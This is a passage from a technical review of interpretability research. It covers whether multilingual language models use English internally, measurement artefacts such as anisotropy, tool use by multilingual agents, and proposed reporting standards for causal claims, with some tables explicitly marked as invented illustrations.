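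The debate largely began with *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave the French for "flower" and left the Chinese blank. The prompt contained no English, and the right answer was a single Chinese character. The researchers applied the logit lens to every layer at the last token and recorded the probabilities of that character and of the English word "flower".

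Both probabilities were close to zero in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply and then declined, while that of the Chinese character grew slowly and rose sharply only in the last five layers. The pattern was similar in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and it also held for German, French and Russian. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, however, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one.

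Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to predict the final output and so would not have shown the English reading they were looking for.

"Do Llamas Work in English?" suggests that Llama-2's middle layers work in an abstract "concept space" that happens to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. It does not conclude that the model translates into English and back. The paper measured output alignment with the logit lens, which can't show whether later layers need the English component.

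In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the stronger claim that models choose content words in English. They had four newer models write whole sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the lens readings. It often did for nouns and verbs, but in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B it rarely did for articles and prepositions. For Mandarin, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared ranged from 41% in Aya, which was trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B, which the researchers list as trained only on English.

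They also steered the models by adding one vector for a topic and another for the output language. Topic vectors derived from English text worked better than vectors derived from text in the output language. This is causal evidence, which a lens doesn't provide, but it shows only that the English directions are effective. The models know English best, so English text may give a cleaner estimate of a direction that the languages share.

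The language that appears in the lens also depends on training. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on translation from English to Chinese. English dominated most layers of Llama 3.1-8B, while Chinese dominated most layers of a Llama-2 model with extra training on Chinese. In Aya-23-8B, English was strongest, but Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target language, also appeared. The English readings in this example are hard to interpret because the prompt contained English.

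### Three readouts of the same activations

All of these lens results came from the raw logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues tested how much the choice of readout matters, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. They compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with a *Gaussian mixture*, which doesn't use the vocabulary. To build it, they ran each model on text in every language and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each language's activations at each layer. Given a new activation, the mixture returns the probability that it came from each language's distribution.

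Getting a language out of a lens takes more work when the text has no single right continuation. The researchers used the lens to generate a few words from an intermediate layer, then had a separate classifier identify the language. Every readout therefore ended in the same form, a probability q(ℓ) for each candidate language ℓ, which they summarised with four measures:

- *Entropy*, −Σ q(ℓ) log q(ℓ), is high when the probability is spread over many languages.
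- *Dominance* is the probability of the top language.
- The *pivot rate* is the share of prompts on which the top language is not the one that the task calls for.
- *Agreement* is the share of prompts on which two readouts have the same top language.

The table gives invented readings for one French prompt.

| Readout | English | French | Turkish | Entropy in bits | Pivot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
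| Logit lens | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 | Yes, to English |
| Tuned lens | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.57 | No |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.16 | No |

The tuned lens and the mixture give the same top language here, but one is twice as spread out as the other, so comparing only the top language can miss a large difference.

The real readings roughly followed this pattern. In the later layers, especially between 50% and 75% of the way through the network, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the mixture did. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. In Bayazit and colleagues' comparison, the stronger bias towards English appears mainly in the raw logit lens, although they attribute it to lens-based methods in general. The tuned lens, like the mixture, favoured the languages of the task. That isn't good evidence against an English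 stage either, for the reason Wendler and colleagues gave, and Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

The mixture also showed languages mixing earlier. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, the mixture's dominance dropped sharply near the first layers and recovered from the middle onwards, whereas the lens readings generally changed much later. English still appeared in the mixture's readings. Aya-23 had a marked but temporary rise in pivots to English, but in Apertus-8B, one of the most multilingual models, nearly all pivots were to other languages.

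Changing the subject matter of the text had little effect on these patterns. Training the models to follow instructions also had little effect, although the researchers had expected it to increase the share of English. In two model families with public checkpoints, agreement between the mixture and the logit lens stayed low throughout training.

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the readouts capture different aspects of multilingual processing. An activation can lie among those for French text and still point towards English words, so both readouts can be correct. They add that nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so they cannot say which readout comes closest to the computation. They ran no interventions themselves, but they cite patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues, which suggest that a model's output language and the concept it expresses are partly separable.

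### When a score discards the language

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) applied four scores to 21 models from five families to measure how far the models share activations across languages. They attribute most of the disagreement they found to faulty measurement.

*Anisotropy* is the tendency of activations to cluster in a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. If we add 10 to the third entry of each, their cosine similarity becomes 0.99, although the difference between the vectors hasn't changed. In the models studied, two random activations typically had a cosine similarity between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers with the most sharing. Anisotropic activations also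 often have nearly all their variance in a few directions. Holmström and colleagues measured this by counting the principal components needed to cover 98% of the variance.

Two of their scores, linear CKA and *average neuron-wise correlation* (ANC), compare translated sentences. ANC correlates each unit's activations across the translations and averages the absolute values of those correlations over units.

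The other two scores use individual tokens. The first, λ, is the share of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. Each language's distribution is one Gaussian in a mixture, fitted to the principal components that cover 98% of the variance.

The second, *interlingual local overlap* (ILO), pools the tokens of all ten languages and finds each token's five nearest neighbours. For each language, B is the share of tokens whose neighbours include at least three other languages, and R is the share of the other languages that appear among the neighbours of any of its tokens. The score is 2BR/(B + R), averaged over languages. If R is 1, an ILO of 0.44 means that about 28% of tokens have neighbours from at least three other languages.

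| Model | λ | ILO | Components kept | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B (mostly English) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 3,477 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1,702 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.65 |

The transfer score is a model's accuracy on a task in other languages after training on that task in English. Measured by λ, XGLM shares no more across languages than OPT, which was trained on little text in languages other than English. Measured by ILO, XGLM shares slightly more than BLOOM. Its transfer score is much closer to BLOOM's than to OPT's.

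The cause is the step that discards components. In the last three models, two components cover 98% of the variance, so the calculation of λ leaves out the thousands of others. Holmström and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the language from the retained and discarded parts of the activation. At layers where λ was high, accuracy was near chance in the two retained dimensions but 96–99% in the discarded ones.

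The values of λ fit this explanation. If the retained plane holds no information about language, a token is equally likely to fit any of the ten clouds best. It then fits its own language's cloud best one time in ten, so λ is 0.9, almost exactly the value for Qwen3 and SmolLM3. In XGLM, the retained dimensions still identify the language, so each token usually fits its own language's cloud best and λ stays near zero.

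ILO doesn't require activations to lack information about the language. A few directions can encode the language while tokens from different languages lie close together in the rest. Probes on the full activation identified the language with at least 96% accuracy at every layer of every model, so no model in the study would count as sharing anything if sharing required that information to be absent.

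BLOOM-560M shows how λ can exaggerate a change. After the model was trained to follow instructions, its λ rose from 0.21 to 0.84, but its ILO rose only from 0.25 to 0.37. The number of components at the peak layer had fallen from 20 to 2, which probably explains much of the rise in λ.

The same problem may affect the mixture that Bayazit and colleagues used, because they also kept only the components covering 98% of the variance. If a model's retained dimensions held little information about language, the mixture would spread its probability over many languages and dominance would fall, just as it would with early mixing. The two studies have no models in common, so it isn't known whether this happened. Counting the retained components and training a language probe on the discarded ones would test this with fairly little compute.

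### Which score predicts transfer between languages?

To compare the scores with practical performance, Holmström and colleagues trained each model on five tasks in English and tested it on the same tasks in up to nine other languages. The p-values in the last column of the table come from shuffling the transfer scores only among models of the same family. A small p-value therefore means that the score predicts transfer among related models, and doesn't merely distinguish one family from another.

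| Score | Rank correlation with transfer | After adjusting for model size | p-value within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Holmström and colleagues suggest that CKA does badly because the direction shared by all activations inflates it. That can't be the whole explanation, since linear CKA doesn't change when the same vector is added to every activation. However, a few directions with high variance can still dominate it.

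CKA's invariance to rotation may matter more, because transfer, like cross-probing, requires the languages to share coordinates. ANC compares the same unit across languages, and ILO puts all the languages in one space, so rotating one language's activations would generally lower both. Applying such a rotation and recomputing the scores would show how much each depends on shared coordinates, though not whether real models differ in this way.

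Holmström and colleagues recommend ILO because it is the only score that passed all the checks, though "not as a validated measure of sharing". They point out that the 21 models are closer to five independent ones, because models in the same family share training data and a tokeniser. Diverse training data could also produce both a high ILO and good transfer without either causing the other. ILO may have an unfair advantage because, like transfer, it depends on how languages mix locally. The ten languages are all fairly well represented in training data, so the ranking might not hold for rarer ones.

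Their results also include a clear exception. XGLM-7.5B has the lowest ILO in its family (0.24) but the best average over the five tasks (0.60). ILO also doesn't measure whether neighbouring tokens mean the same thing, so commas from ten languages could make a well-mixed neighbourhood.

Anisotropy makes scores that rely on the directions with the most variance less reliable, but none of this shows that it harms the models themselves. Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the two families with the best transfer, were also the most extreme on both diagnostics.

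### Taking English out of an agent's working

Another kind of test interferes with the English that a model writes. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave the same tasks in 41 languages to agents, which are language models that work in steps and call tools, here including Translate, Search and Calc. The researchers recorded each call but did not execute it. Among the models that followed the required format, Translate was the most-used tool on all five public benchmarks. The agents' written reasoning was about 99% plain Latin characters, even for prompts in Devanagari or Tamil script.

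The researchers then either removed the Translate tool or required it as the first step on tasks in other languages. They measured how similar an agent's sequences of tool calls were for the same task in two languages. If translation leads the agent to handle different languages in the same way, removing the tool should make the sequences less similar, and requiring it should make them more similar.

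At first, removing a tool seemed to have the opposite effect, increasing similarity in all four models tested. But removal also shortens the sequences, and short sequences score as more similar regardless of their content. The researchers corrected for this by matching sequences on length, in two directions.

| Model | Runs already starting with Translate | Change after removing it | Change after requiring it |
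|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 43% | +0.002 and +0.006 | +0.011 and +0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70% | −0.043 and −0.035 | +0.064 and +0.067 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 81% | −0.051 and +0.012 | +0.024 and +0.015 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84% | −0.023 and +0.066 | −0.011 and −0.012 |

Mukherjee and colleagues say removal was harmful in three of the four models. They normally accept a result only if both directions of matching give the same sign, and by that rule the harm is clear only in Gemma. For Llama-4 and Qwen3, they rely on individual benchmarks, where the prediction held on four of six.

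The evidence from requiring translation is stronger. Requiring it helped on five of six benchmarks for both Sarvam and Gemma, three for Llama-4 and two for Qwen3. It tended to help more often where agents had been translating less. The researchers had written down this prediction for two of the models before testing them.

Two of the models, Gemma and Sarvam, were also told to reason in the language of the task. On tasks in non-Latin scripts, Gemma complied in 0.79% of runs and Sarvam in 0.08%. This shows how persistent their default reasoning language is, but because the models so rarely switched, it can't show what would happen if they did.

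Mukherjee and colleagues overstate the connection when they present their results as the behavioural counterpart of the lens findings. A call to Translate is English in the agent's written output. An agent could write all its working in English without its middle layers favouring English words, or answer directly in Hindi while its middle layers did favour them. The study also measures consistency between languages, which can be high even when the answers are wrong.

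### A similar dispute about programming languages

Models trained on code have prompted a similar debate. Some geometric studies found that C-like languages or Go were central in these models' activations, while studies of model output pointed to Python. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) first looked for measurement problems and found two, anisotropy and code length. Rust solutions were about six times as long as Python solutions to comparable problems. In one model, the correlation between the length of a language's code and its apparent closeness to English reached 0.96 in absolute value.

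Once the activations were centred and the code was matched for length, no programming language was consistently central. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to the English descriptions of the problems, and Java, C, C++ and Go were farthest.

Diera and colleagues then used Procrustes rotations to map two sets of activations into the space of a third language and checked whether solutions to the same problem still matched. For matching code with code, no intermediate language stood out, and Python ranked tenth out of eleven. For matching English descriptions with code, Ruby and Python worked best as intermediates. Python can therefore have a special role when people ask for code in English without being central among programming languages. They note that the test imposes the intermediate space, so it doesn't show that models pass through any of these languages when they write code.

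### Five sources of disagreement

Disputes like these have at least five possible sources, which call for different tests.

| Source | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different estimands | Write out what each number means and check whether both statements can be true of one network | Logit lens and tuned lens in Bayazit and colleagues |
| Different layers or positions | Run both methods at every layer and at the same positions | Final token in Wendler and colleagues, middle of the prompt in Bayazit and colleagues |
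| Different invariances | Shift, rotate or rescale the activations and see which scores change | Probably CKA and ANC in Holmström and colleagues |
| A failed assumption | Test the assumption directly, or try the method where the answer is known | λ in Holmström and colleagues |
| Contradictory findings about the same quantity | Repeat both measurements on the same model, inputs and sites | Possibly the location of language-specific neurons in Trinley and colleagues |

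In the two large comparisons, Bayazit and colleagues attribute the conflicts between methods mostly to different aspects of processing, while Holmström and colleagues attribute them mostly to artefacts. Each explanation seems right about part of the evidence. The gap between the logit lens and the tuned lens comes from their estimands, since the logit lens tests compatibility with the final coordinates and the tuned lens predicts the final output. Discarded components can't explain the gap, because neither lens discards any. The mixture's early mixing could still be an artefact. In the other study, the failure of λ is an artefact, but CKA may be correctly measuring something that has little to do with transfer.

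Differences in what two papers measure can also explain their apparent conflict about function words. Schut and colleagues found that articles and prepositions rarely pass through English, whereas *Language Defaults Before Content* found almost half the probability on English function words at one layer. The first result concerns the English equivalent of the word the model goes on to write, while the second is a total over all English function words at the end of the prompt. If a lens put a high probability on "the" just before the model wrote a noun, that would be consistent with both results.

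Layers and positions are easier to check. Bayazit and colleagues took all their readouts on open-ended text from the same part of the prompt, so position can't explain the disagreement between them. Holmström and colleagues used the peak layer for λ and ILO but averaged over layers for CKA and ANC. Summarising all four in the same way did not change their ranking.

Assumptions can also fail in behavioural studies. In the agent experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B produced no readable tool calls in 76.4% of its runs, because it described its actions in ordinary sentences that the software couldn't parse. Two empty sequences of tool calls count as identical, so the model got the study's two highest raw scores for consistency across languages despite an accuracy below 2%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its measured accuracy 26-fold, but accuracy on the readable outputs barely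 changed.

None of these cases is clearly a contradiction about the same quantity, though a result from Trinley and colleagues comes close. Kojima and colleagues had found language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last layers of other models. Trinley and colleagues applied their method to Aya-23-8B and found that the neurons most strongly associated with particular language pairs were mostly in the last five layers. The difference could come from the model or from the text Trinley and colleagues used, which mixed two languages within each sentence. Running Aya-23-8B on text in one language at a time would separate these two explanations.

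The agent study has another candidate. For Llama-4 and Qwen3, the two directions of length matching used the same runs but gave opposite signs for the effect of removing Translate. If the effect depends on sequence length, the two directions average it over different lengths and so estimate different quantities. If it doesn't, at least one of the estimates has the wrong sign.

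## How to make interpretability studies comparable

In the debate about multilingual models, establishing whether two conflicting results concerned the same quantity took a lot of work. Much of that work would have been unnecessary if each paper had stated exactly what it measured, on which inputs and against which baseline. Several recent papers propose standards for reporting these details. They support their proposals mostly with arguments and examples of past mistakes, because there is little direct evidence that papers that follow such standards have more reliable findings.

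### Matching the claim to the estimand

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims by three levels of causal question, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Association* questions are about whether two things occur together, such as a pattern of activations and a refusal. *Intervention* questions are about whether changing one changes the other, on average over some set of prompts. *Counterfactual* questions are about a single case, such as whether a different value of a certain activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards.

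Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at the next. A probe may predict refusal from layer 12 activations only because an earlier layer computed something else that affects both those activations and the refusal. Researchers can test this by intervening at layer 12, but not by training a more accurate probe.

Interventions and counterfactuals are harder to tell apart. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have output if layer 5 had held its activation for "The Colosseum is in". In Pearl's scheme, we first infer from the actual run everything else that determined the output, then replace the activation, then recompute the output with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching only replaces the activation, so most counterfactual claims in interpretability are claims about interventions.

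That seems too strict for a neural network. In medicine, nobody can give the same patient both treatments under identical conditions, but an interpretability researcher has the prompt and the weights, which determine the output if there is no random sampling. Rerunning the prompt with one altered activation therefore seems to answer the counterfactual question about that activation. One of the research questions that Joshi and colleagues themselves list is when patching gives counterfactual answers. Claims about concepts are still difficult, because to say what would have happened "if the model had not taken the user for a doctor", someone must decide which activations to change and which to leave alone.

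Joshi and colleagues also compare what five families of methods estimate with what researchers usually want to know.

| Family | What researchers want to know | Estimand | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, such as saliency maps | Which parts of the input were responsible for the output? | How sensitive the output is to small changes near one input | Whether the model behaves this way in general |
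| Probing | Does the model encode the concept? | How well a boundary in activation space separates examples with and without the concept | Whether the model uses the concept |
| Causal and circuit methods, such as patching | Which components produce the behaviour? | The change in output when a researcher replaces an activation | Whether other components would have the same effect |
| Decomposition, such as sparse autoencoders | What are the basic units of representation? | The factors that best satisfy a training objective | Whether other factors would satisfy it as well |
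| Methods with a stated theory, such as DAS | Does the network contain this structure? | A structure, up to a stated set of equivalents | Whether the theory's assumptions hold |

As the table shows, the level alone does not fully describe a measurement. CKA scores, probe accuracies and logit-lens readings are all associations, yet they measure different things. Joshi and colleagues put the logit lens in the same family as probes, although the logit lens is not fitted to any concept. Authors therefore need to state the full estimand, for example "the accuracy of a linear probe for grammatical number on the residual stream at layer 8".

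Joshi and colleagues measured how often claims go beyond their evidence. They had Claude Opus 4.5 extract 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and assign each claim one level for its method and another for its wording. The wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5% of claims. In 12.4% it was two levels higher, typically because researchers had trained a probe and then written that the model "encodes" something. Claims went beyond their evidence about as often in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so the need to be brief doesn't explain the mismatch.

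That figure is quite uncertain. When seven language models rated the same claims again, the share they judged too strong ranged from 34% to 66%. The result also depends on what "encodes" means. The raters' instructions classed it as a counterfactual word, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors lists it under association. By the checklist, "encodes" is an acceptable way to describe a probe's results. Joshi and colleagues say that their study measures how readers could misread a claim, not whether the findings are reliable. The simplest remedy is for each paper to define verbs such as "encodes".

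### A label depends on the contrast

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. One neuron causes it to write the masculine "el". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". If it stands for "doctor", the model infers gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias, whereas a neuron for "male" merely expresses the gender.

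Suppose a neuron responds to men. On 100 sentences about male doctors and 100 about female nurses, the labels "male" and "doctor" both fit perfectly. If we add 50 sentences about female doctors and 50 about male nurses, "male" still fits all 300 sentences, but "doctor" fits only 200.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that a feature's label holds only relative to the data used for contrast. A direction that separates honest from dishonest texts could equally be labelled "formality" if the honest texts were also the formal ones. They recommend testing a label on several contrast sets, chosen so that the rival concepts vary independently. Testing on only one kind of text can mislead. For example, Lee and colleagues cite a sparse-autoencoder feature for refusal that was found in text formatted as chat but did not generalise to ordinary web text.

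Labelling individual directions within a subspace raises a similar problem. Suppose researchers show that two dimensions of the activations together predict how a model handles audio. The projection onto that plane is the same whichever pair of axes describes it, so calling one axis "speech" and the other "music" needs further evidence, such as inputs on which the two vary separately. Joshi and colleagues suggest that knowing the subspace may be enough for steering, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions.

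### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

The number an intervention produces supports a causal claim only under certain conditions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) call these conditions *identification assumptions*, a term from economics. Economists who claim that a policy raised wages have to explain why the workers it affected were otherwise comparable with the rest. Stating such assumptions has not ended disputes in economics, but it lets critics see which ones to examine.

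Lin and Liu list the assumptions that common interpretability metrics leave untested.

| Method | What papers report | Untested assumption | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in output after the patch | The effect runs only through the proposed circuit, and the circuit is complete | The effect runs through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Steering with sparse-autoencoder features | Change in behaviour when a feature is more active | The features are the model's own basic units | The feature matters, but it could be split further or replaced by others |
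| DAS | Interchange intervention accuracy | The search found a real correspondence | The optimiser found a spurious one |
| Probing with ablation | Change in behaviour after the ablation | The concept is in one place and the ablation removes all of it | Ablation has no effect because the information is spread out |

The earlier cases of dormant pathways and overly flexible maps illustrate the failures in the first and third rows. For the second row, Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, and features of the larger one could be broken down into combinations of other features. Earlier papers had attributed behaviour to individual features without stating that doing so assumed a single correct set of features.

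Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether their claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each, and discuss how the conclusions would change if a key assumption failed. For each core assumption, authors should also do at least one of three things: test it directly, analyse how sensitive the results are to it, or say what finding would count against it.

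One coder examined ten well-known papers to show that current practice falls short. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a metric such as faithfulness as if it established the causal claim, and three more did so in part. The other two, both about how such methods fail, clearly separated the metric from the claim.

A second audit covered 30 papers and reports that none had a section dedicated to assumptions. This is weak evidence, because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they would not have seen such a section. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a metric for an assumption, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements. The coders agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance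 and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu think this low agreement strengthens their case, since clear disclosures would have been easy to code. It could also mean that the coding rules were unclear or that abstracts contain too little information.

The audits describe what papers leave out but give no evidence that disclosure improves research. Lin and Liu acknowledge the risk that authors will paste in standard paragraphs. The requirement to give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible finding that would count against each core assumption seems the hardest to meet with standard text, and is probably the most useful. If the early papers on sparse autoencoders had met it, they might have included, or at least proposed, the comparison between autoencoders of different sizes that Leask and colleagues later made.

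### Running several methods on the same activations

When two papers apply different methods to different prompts, a disagreement between their results could come from the methods or the prompts. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by running several methods on the same activations, with the same inputs and the same definition of the variable. They then need a way to decide how much agreement to expect.

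Psychologists have had a way to compare measurement methods since 1959, when Campbell and Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several traits, each with several methods, and correlate all the results. A measurement has *convergent validity* if it correlates strongly with other measurements of the same trait, and *discriminant validity* if it correlates less strongly with measurements of different traits. The matrix also shows whether results correlate merely because they come from the same method.

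Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. Accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, ranked the models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

The same check would work inside a model. Suppose researchers measure whether the user is a doctor and whether the message is formal, using both a probe and a sparse-autoencoder feature for each. They take all four measurements on the same 500 messages and find these correlations (the figures are invented).

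| | Doctor, probe | Doctor, feature | Formality, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, feature | 0.65 | | |
| Formality, probe | 0.70 | 0.20 | |
| Formality, feature | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The two readings for "doctor" agree fairly well, but the doctor probe agrees even better with the formality probe. If this were because doctors write more formally in these messages, the doctor and formality features should also correlate strongly, but their correlation is only 0.25. More likely, both probes learned from training examples in which the doctors wrote formally. Testing the doctor probe alone on similar examples would not have revealed this.

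Low agreement between two methods suggests a problem only if both are meant to estimate the same quantity. A probe and a lens can disagree about "doctor" even when both work correctly, because the probe measures representation and the lens measures output alignment. Desai and colleagues face a similar ambiguity with reasoning benchmarks. Two benchmarks may correlate weakly because one is bad or because they define reasoning in different but legitimate ways.

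The closest thing to such a test in interpretability is *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. It compares twelve methods for tracing a language model's output back to the training documents that influenced it, and measures their similarity to one another in five ways. CKA and a nearest-neighbour version of it compare how the methods represent documents, while the other three measures compare how the methods rank documents by influence. For each measure, the paper arranges the methods in a tree in which similar methods join early, and then correlates the trees.

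The trees from the two measures of document representation correlated at about 0.70, and those from the three ranking measures at 0.57 to 0.61. Trees from measures of different quantities correlated at only about 0.02 to 0.30. Trees from a single measure applied to different models and tasks correlated at 0.71 to 0.80 on average, so 0.70 between two different measures is about as high as one could expect.

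The low correlations are more informative than the high ones because they show that similarity of representation can't substitute for similarity of ranking. The high correlations arise partly because the measures share formulas. CKA and its nearest-neighbour version are variants of one calculation, and two of the three ranking measures are standard rank correlations. Campbell and Fiske's test for convergence requires methods that differ more than these do.

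### Testing methods where the answer is known

Several methods can agree and all be wrong, for instance if they rely on the same confound. Researchers can check for this by testing the methods on a model whose contents they already know. Some of the clearest failures in the literature were found this way. Avitan and Golan could tell that flexible fitting often picks the wrong vision model only because they had generated the data from a known one. Liu and Chen planted false mechanisms themselves and showed that activations can look natural even when the mechanism isn't genuine. Li and colleagues taught a model invented biographies, which let them identify descriptions that came from the describing model instead of the model being described.

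For ordinary models, the main common test is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) (Mueller et al., 2025). It compares methods for finding the components that perform a task, and methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) points out that researchers previously had no way to compare methods in either area. In the results published with MIB, DAS was best at locating variables, and sparse-autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons.

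These results are useful, but the test somewhat favors DAS. The correct location in an ordinary model isn't known in advance, so MIB judges a proposed location by intervening there and checking the output. DAS trains on the same kind of intervention, while sparse autoencoders train only to reconstruct activations. The ranking therefore shows which method best finds places where interventions work. The experiments with planted pathways showed that this can differ from which method most accurately describes how the model computes without intervention.

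It is also doubtful whether success in a small model predicts success in a large one. Orgad and colleagues complain that much of the field studies simplified tasks in small models, and that many studies look at a single next token although people use models to write whole texts. In Emneby and colleagues' experiments, replacing an ordinary probe's direction with that of a regularised probe cut the error after an intervention by 99% in a small transformer, but by only 48% in Llama-2-7B. Size may not be the reason, since the tasks also differed and in Llama even DAS did little better, but testing only the small model would have led researchers to expect far too large an improvement in Llama.

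A method's failure to recover a planted mechanism is therefore more informative than its success. If a method can't recover a simple mechanism that researchers built, there is little reason to trust it with a complicated one.

### Controls, seeds, layers and null results

A result is hard to compare with others if the paper reports only the best run at the best layer. The probe controls and anisotropy checks from earlier sections belong in every report that uses those methods, and other readouts need similar baselines. Joshi and colleagues note, for example, that automatic scores for how well a description fits a sparse-autoencoder feature can be high even for random structure, so a score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without the scores for random features.

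Random seeds matter because training the same readout twice can give different results. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features may differ between independently trained sparse autoencoders, while the subspaces those features occupy are reproducible. A claim about a subspace may therefore hold under a new seed even when a claim about a single feature does not. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to vary the prompt templates and the kind of ablation.

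Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose researchers test a probe that only guesses at a yes-or-no variable, using 100 examples at each of 40 layers. Each accuracy will usually fall within 5 points of 50%, but the best of 40 independent results will average about 61%. The inflation is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers give similar results. Researchers can prevent it by choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting the accuracy on another. They should also show the results for every layer, because the pattern across layers is often more informative than its peak.

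A paper that reports no effect should give the largest effect that its data can't rule out. For example, if an intervention changes none of 20 answers, the true rate of change could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The paper should also say whether backup pathways or an incomplete ablation could have hidden an effect. Leaving out null results altogether is worse, because readers then see only the sites where a method happened to work.

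Hu and colleagues place such practices within a longer path from measurement to mechanism, drawing on the history of neuroscience. They propose six principles.

- Every inference depends on the measurement.
- The unit of explanation is a hypothesis. Researchers who start with single neurons should check whether a larger group carries the same information. In the brain's prefrontal cortex, experimenters can still decode task variables after excluding the neurons that respond selectively to them.
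- Information that a component carries is distinct from information that the system uses.
- Showing that a component matters is distinct from showing what it does. If researchers briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits further along.
- Knowing what each part does is distinct from knowing how the parts depend on one another. When researchers briefly silenced a movement-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover in time, which suggests that each side can restore the other.
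- Researchers should look for what stays the same across seeds, tasks and models, and then reconsider the unit of explanation. Some circuits keep roughly the same algorithm as a model trains or grows, while different components carry it out.

These principles help identify the next experiment, but they set no thresholds. Two groups could follow all six and still disagree about how large an effect must be to count as use.

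### Is usefulness a better standard?

Some researchers think interpretability should be judged by what it lets people do, rather than by how its claims are worded. Orgad and colleagues call work *actionable* if its insights lead to decisions outside interpretability that nobody would otherwise have made. They rate work higher the more precisely it specifies the action and the better it demonstrates the benefit. By their standard, a method should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work across settings and seeds, and leave the model's other abilities intact.

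There is good reason to compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning. The benchmark AxBench found that these two often steer language models better than interpretability methods do, which a study comparing only interpretability methods would miss. Orgad and colleagues also argue that practical success makes a finding less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. Lee and colleagues describe one such success with Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on code. Strengthening its features for regular expressions (patterns for searching text) improved the model on examples that needed them.

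Joshi and colleagues reply to a similar proposal by Nanda and colleagues (2025), who would judge methods by their results on well-chosen practice tasks. They argue that success on a practice task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would fit that success but fail elsewhere. Probes built on sparse-autoencoder features have failed in this way when the data changed. On this view, a practical test relies on assumptions just as a causal claim does, but those assumptions go unstated.

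Orgad and colleagues' standard seems better for choosing a tool. A company that wants to detect misuse should install the monitor that catches the most misuse on realistic data, regardless of what the monitor reads. Usefulness is a poor test of claims about what happens inside a model, because a steering vector can work by pushing activations into states the model never reaches by itself, and a correct account of a mechanism may have no application yet. Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic approach and the search for complete understanding as separate orientations with different goals, which seems sensible. In practice, both standards require strong baselines, several seeds and tests in new settings.

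### A reporting table for one claim

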